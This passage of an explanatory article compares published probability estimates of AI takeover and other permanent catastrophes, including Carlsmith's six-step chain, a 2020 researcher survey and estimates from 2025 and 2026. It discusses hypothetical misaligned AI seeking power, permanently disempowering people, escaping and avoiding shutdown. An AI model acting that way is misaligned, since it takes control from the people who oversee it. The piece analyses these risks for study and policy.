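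He also asked readers not to take the numbers too literally, saying they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might give 33% one day and 66% another. The estimates take into account people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. He would put the probability of a takeover at about 50% if no one tried to avoid it.

One commenter on Young's post questions whether a future has to be either good or irreversibly spoiled. For example, an immortal dictator might become kinder after thousands of years, and humanity might then have a good future. Whether his rule belongs in the 46% depends on how long a bad period has to last to count as irreversible.

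### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Other estimates cover a single route by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Carlsmith's 2021 report used six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
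| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. The last figure, 95%, is the probability that permanent disempowerment would be a terrible outcome, which it might not be if, for example, the AI systems turned out to be cooperative and governed well. It isn't the share of AI takeovers that would be permanent, because the fifth step already covers permanence.

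The fifth step is closer to an estimate of the share of catastrophes that are permanent, though it also includes the chance that the takeover succeeds at all. Carlsmith's fourth step involves damage of about a trillion dollars or more. If that happened, he thought there was a 40% chance that nearly everyone would permanently lose power, so he expected people to prevent that outcome more often than not.

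Carlsmith's estimate becomes about 8% (5% ÷ 65%) if people can build the necessary AI by 2070. This figure is more comparable to the contest essay's 5.7%, although the essay's "loss of control" also includes accidents, such as an automated military system starting a war. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post that introduced the report, argued that 5% was far too low because it implied about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070. He suspected that splitting the argument into many steps had lowered the estimate. Each added step can multiply the estimate by a number less than one, and the event might still happen by a route that skips a step.

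Carlsmith replied that not splitting an argument into steps is also risky, because people may overlook how many things have to go wrong. He doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk, and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. Another commenter said that good forecasters often split questions into steps, but that listing many plausible routes to a disaster can make people overestimate the risk. The contest essay might have this problem, since it adds up 16 combinations.

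### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI agents, a 30% chance that they are dangerously misaligned by default, and a 30% chance that researchers then fail to fix the problem. He gave a 40% chance that people would not shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could then kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 2.6%.

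His fourth step covers recovery from a failed attempt. Without it, the estimate would be 6.5%, so his relative optimism depends a good deal on people noticing a near miss and acting on it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the calculation assumes failures are more independent than they are and relies too heavily on warning shots. A company that failed to align its AI because it was rushing might ignore a near miss for the same reason.

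Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment at about 8%. Adding the 2.6% for misaligned AI gives a total of 10.6%, of which misalignment would account for about 25%. He left out futures that are merely much worse than they could have been, although he thinks they involve a greater loss of value.

In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), William MacAskill put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition. He also described a broader view that he shares with several more pessimistic researchers, which puts the risk from AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He named human coups and concentration of power as other existential challenges but gave no separate probabilities for them.

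*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) gives a single estimate for extinction and other irreversible disasters. Its author's estimate a year earlier was 3.38%. Most of the increase comes from a change in method, which he made because he decided he had been discounting his own reasoning too heavily. He now averages the 42.22% that his reasoning gives with the superforecasters' 0.88%, weighting theirs at 60%. But the 0.88% is the probability they gave to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. It leaves out permanent dictatorships, which his definition of doom can include, so he is averaging answers to two different questions.

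Before that averaging, he gave a 14.58% chance that people come close to doom and pull back in time. So he expected about 74% of dangerous situations to end in doom (42.22 ÷ 56.8), down from about 84% a year earlier. Although his overall estimate of doom rose, he had become more hopeful that people would stop a rogue AI, partly because of how governments and companies reacted to the incidents of 2026.

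### A survey of AI safety researchers

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 for their paper *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 people, and 75 responded. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

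On average they gave 16% to a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, 16% to many AI systems that seek influence and eventually seize it, and 18% to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some of their influence. These three scenarios total about half. War and misuse together received 26%, and other scenarios received 25%.

The third scenario is much like gradual disempowerment. Moving it out of the takeover category would reduce takeover's share from about half to about a third. The scenario also requires only a permanent loss of "some" influence, which is less than losing control of the future altogether.

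The format may have influenced the result. Three of the six options were forms of takeover, so someone who knew nothing and divided the probability evenly would also have given takeover 50%. The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, close to an even split. Individual researchers disagreed a lot, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

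The boundary between AI and other causes was also unclear. A nuclear war could count as a catastrophe due to AI if better AI would have prevented it, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases.

### Comparing the breakdowns

In this table, "takeover" includes the contest essay's broader category of loss of control.

| Estimate | What it assumes or covers | Takeover | Other routes | Takeover's share of permanent loss |
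|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2020 | Given an existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Misaligned AI only, by 2070 | 5% | Not estimated | Unknown |
| Christiano, 2023 | Within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | 24% | 48% |
| Contest essay, 2023 | Given AGI by 2070, over 1,000 years | 5.7% | 6.0% | 49% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment; other routes in the near future | 2.6% | About 8% | About 25% |
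| MacAskill, 2025 | Existential risk from AI, 1% to 10% in total | Not separated | Not separated | Unknown |
| *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, 2026 | Extinction or similarly irreversible harm, 17.42% in total | Not separated | Not separated | Unknown |

Three of the shares are almost identical, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey's format favored an even split, and the contest essay based its tree on a classification of takeover scenarios that Clarke had helped write. Christiano's estimate and the essay's both attribute about half of permanent loss to takeover, but his total probability of permanent loss is about four times the essay's.

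Much of the difference in totals comes from what each estimate counts as permanent loss. Christiano includes unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, even if nearly everyone survives, while Bentham's Bulldog counts only extinction or permanent disempowerment. Bentham's Bulldog also gives an unusually low estimate for takeover because he thinks ordinary training will probably produce AI that is safe enough. That difference would remain even if everyone used the same definitions.

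The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 excludes later takeovers, whereas the survey had no deadline. A short period leaves out slow losses such as gradual disempowerment, which might take decades. A long one includes them, but forecasters must then judge what people would still be able to do centuries after a catastrophe.

### What the numbers can support

Nobody can check these estimates against outcomes, because by the contest essay's definition it could take 1,000 years to find out whether a dystopia was unrecoverable. People who examine the same argument also reach very different estimates. According to the essay, reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates that differed by a factor of about a million.

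In these breakdowns, several people who have thought hard about AI risk treat takeover as only one of the main routes to permanent loss. This matters for policy because preventing misaligned AI from seizing power could do little about a dictator whose AI is perfectly obedient. The breakdowns can't establish whether takeover's true share is 25%, 50% or 90%. The contest essay's figures give anything from 49% to 87%, depending on the permanent share assumed, for which there was almost no direct evidence.

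Forecasters could improve these breakdowns by estimating permanent shares separately for pandemics, wars and dictatorships, because the obstacles to recovery are so different. They could also add predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as how often developers will stop an escaped agent within a day. However, a good record on those questions would be little evidence of whether people could recover once an AI or a dictator held power.
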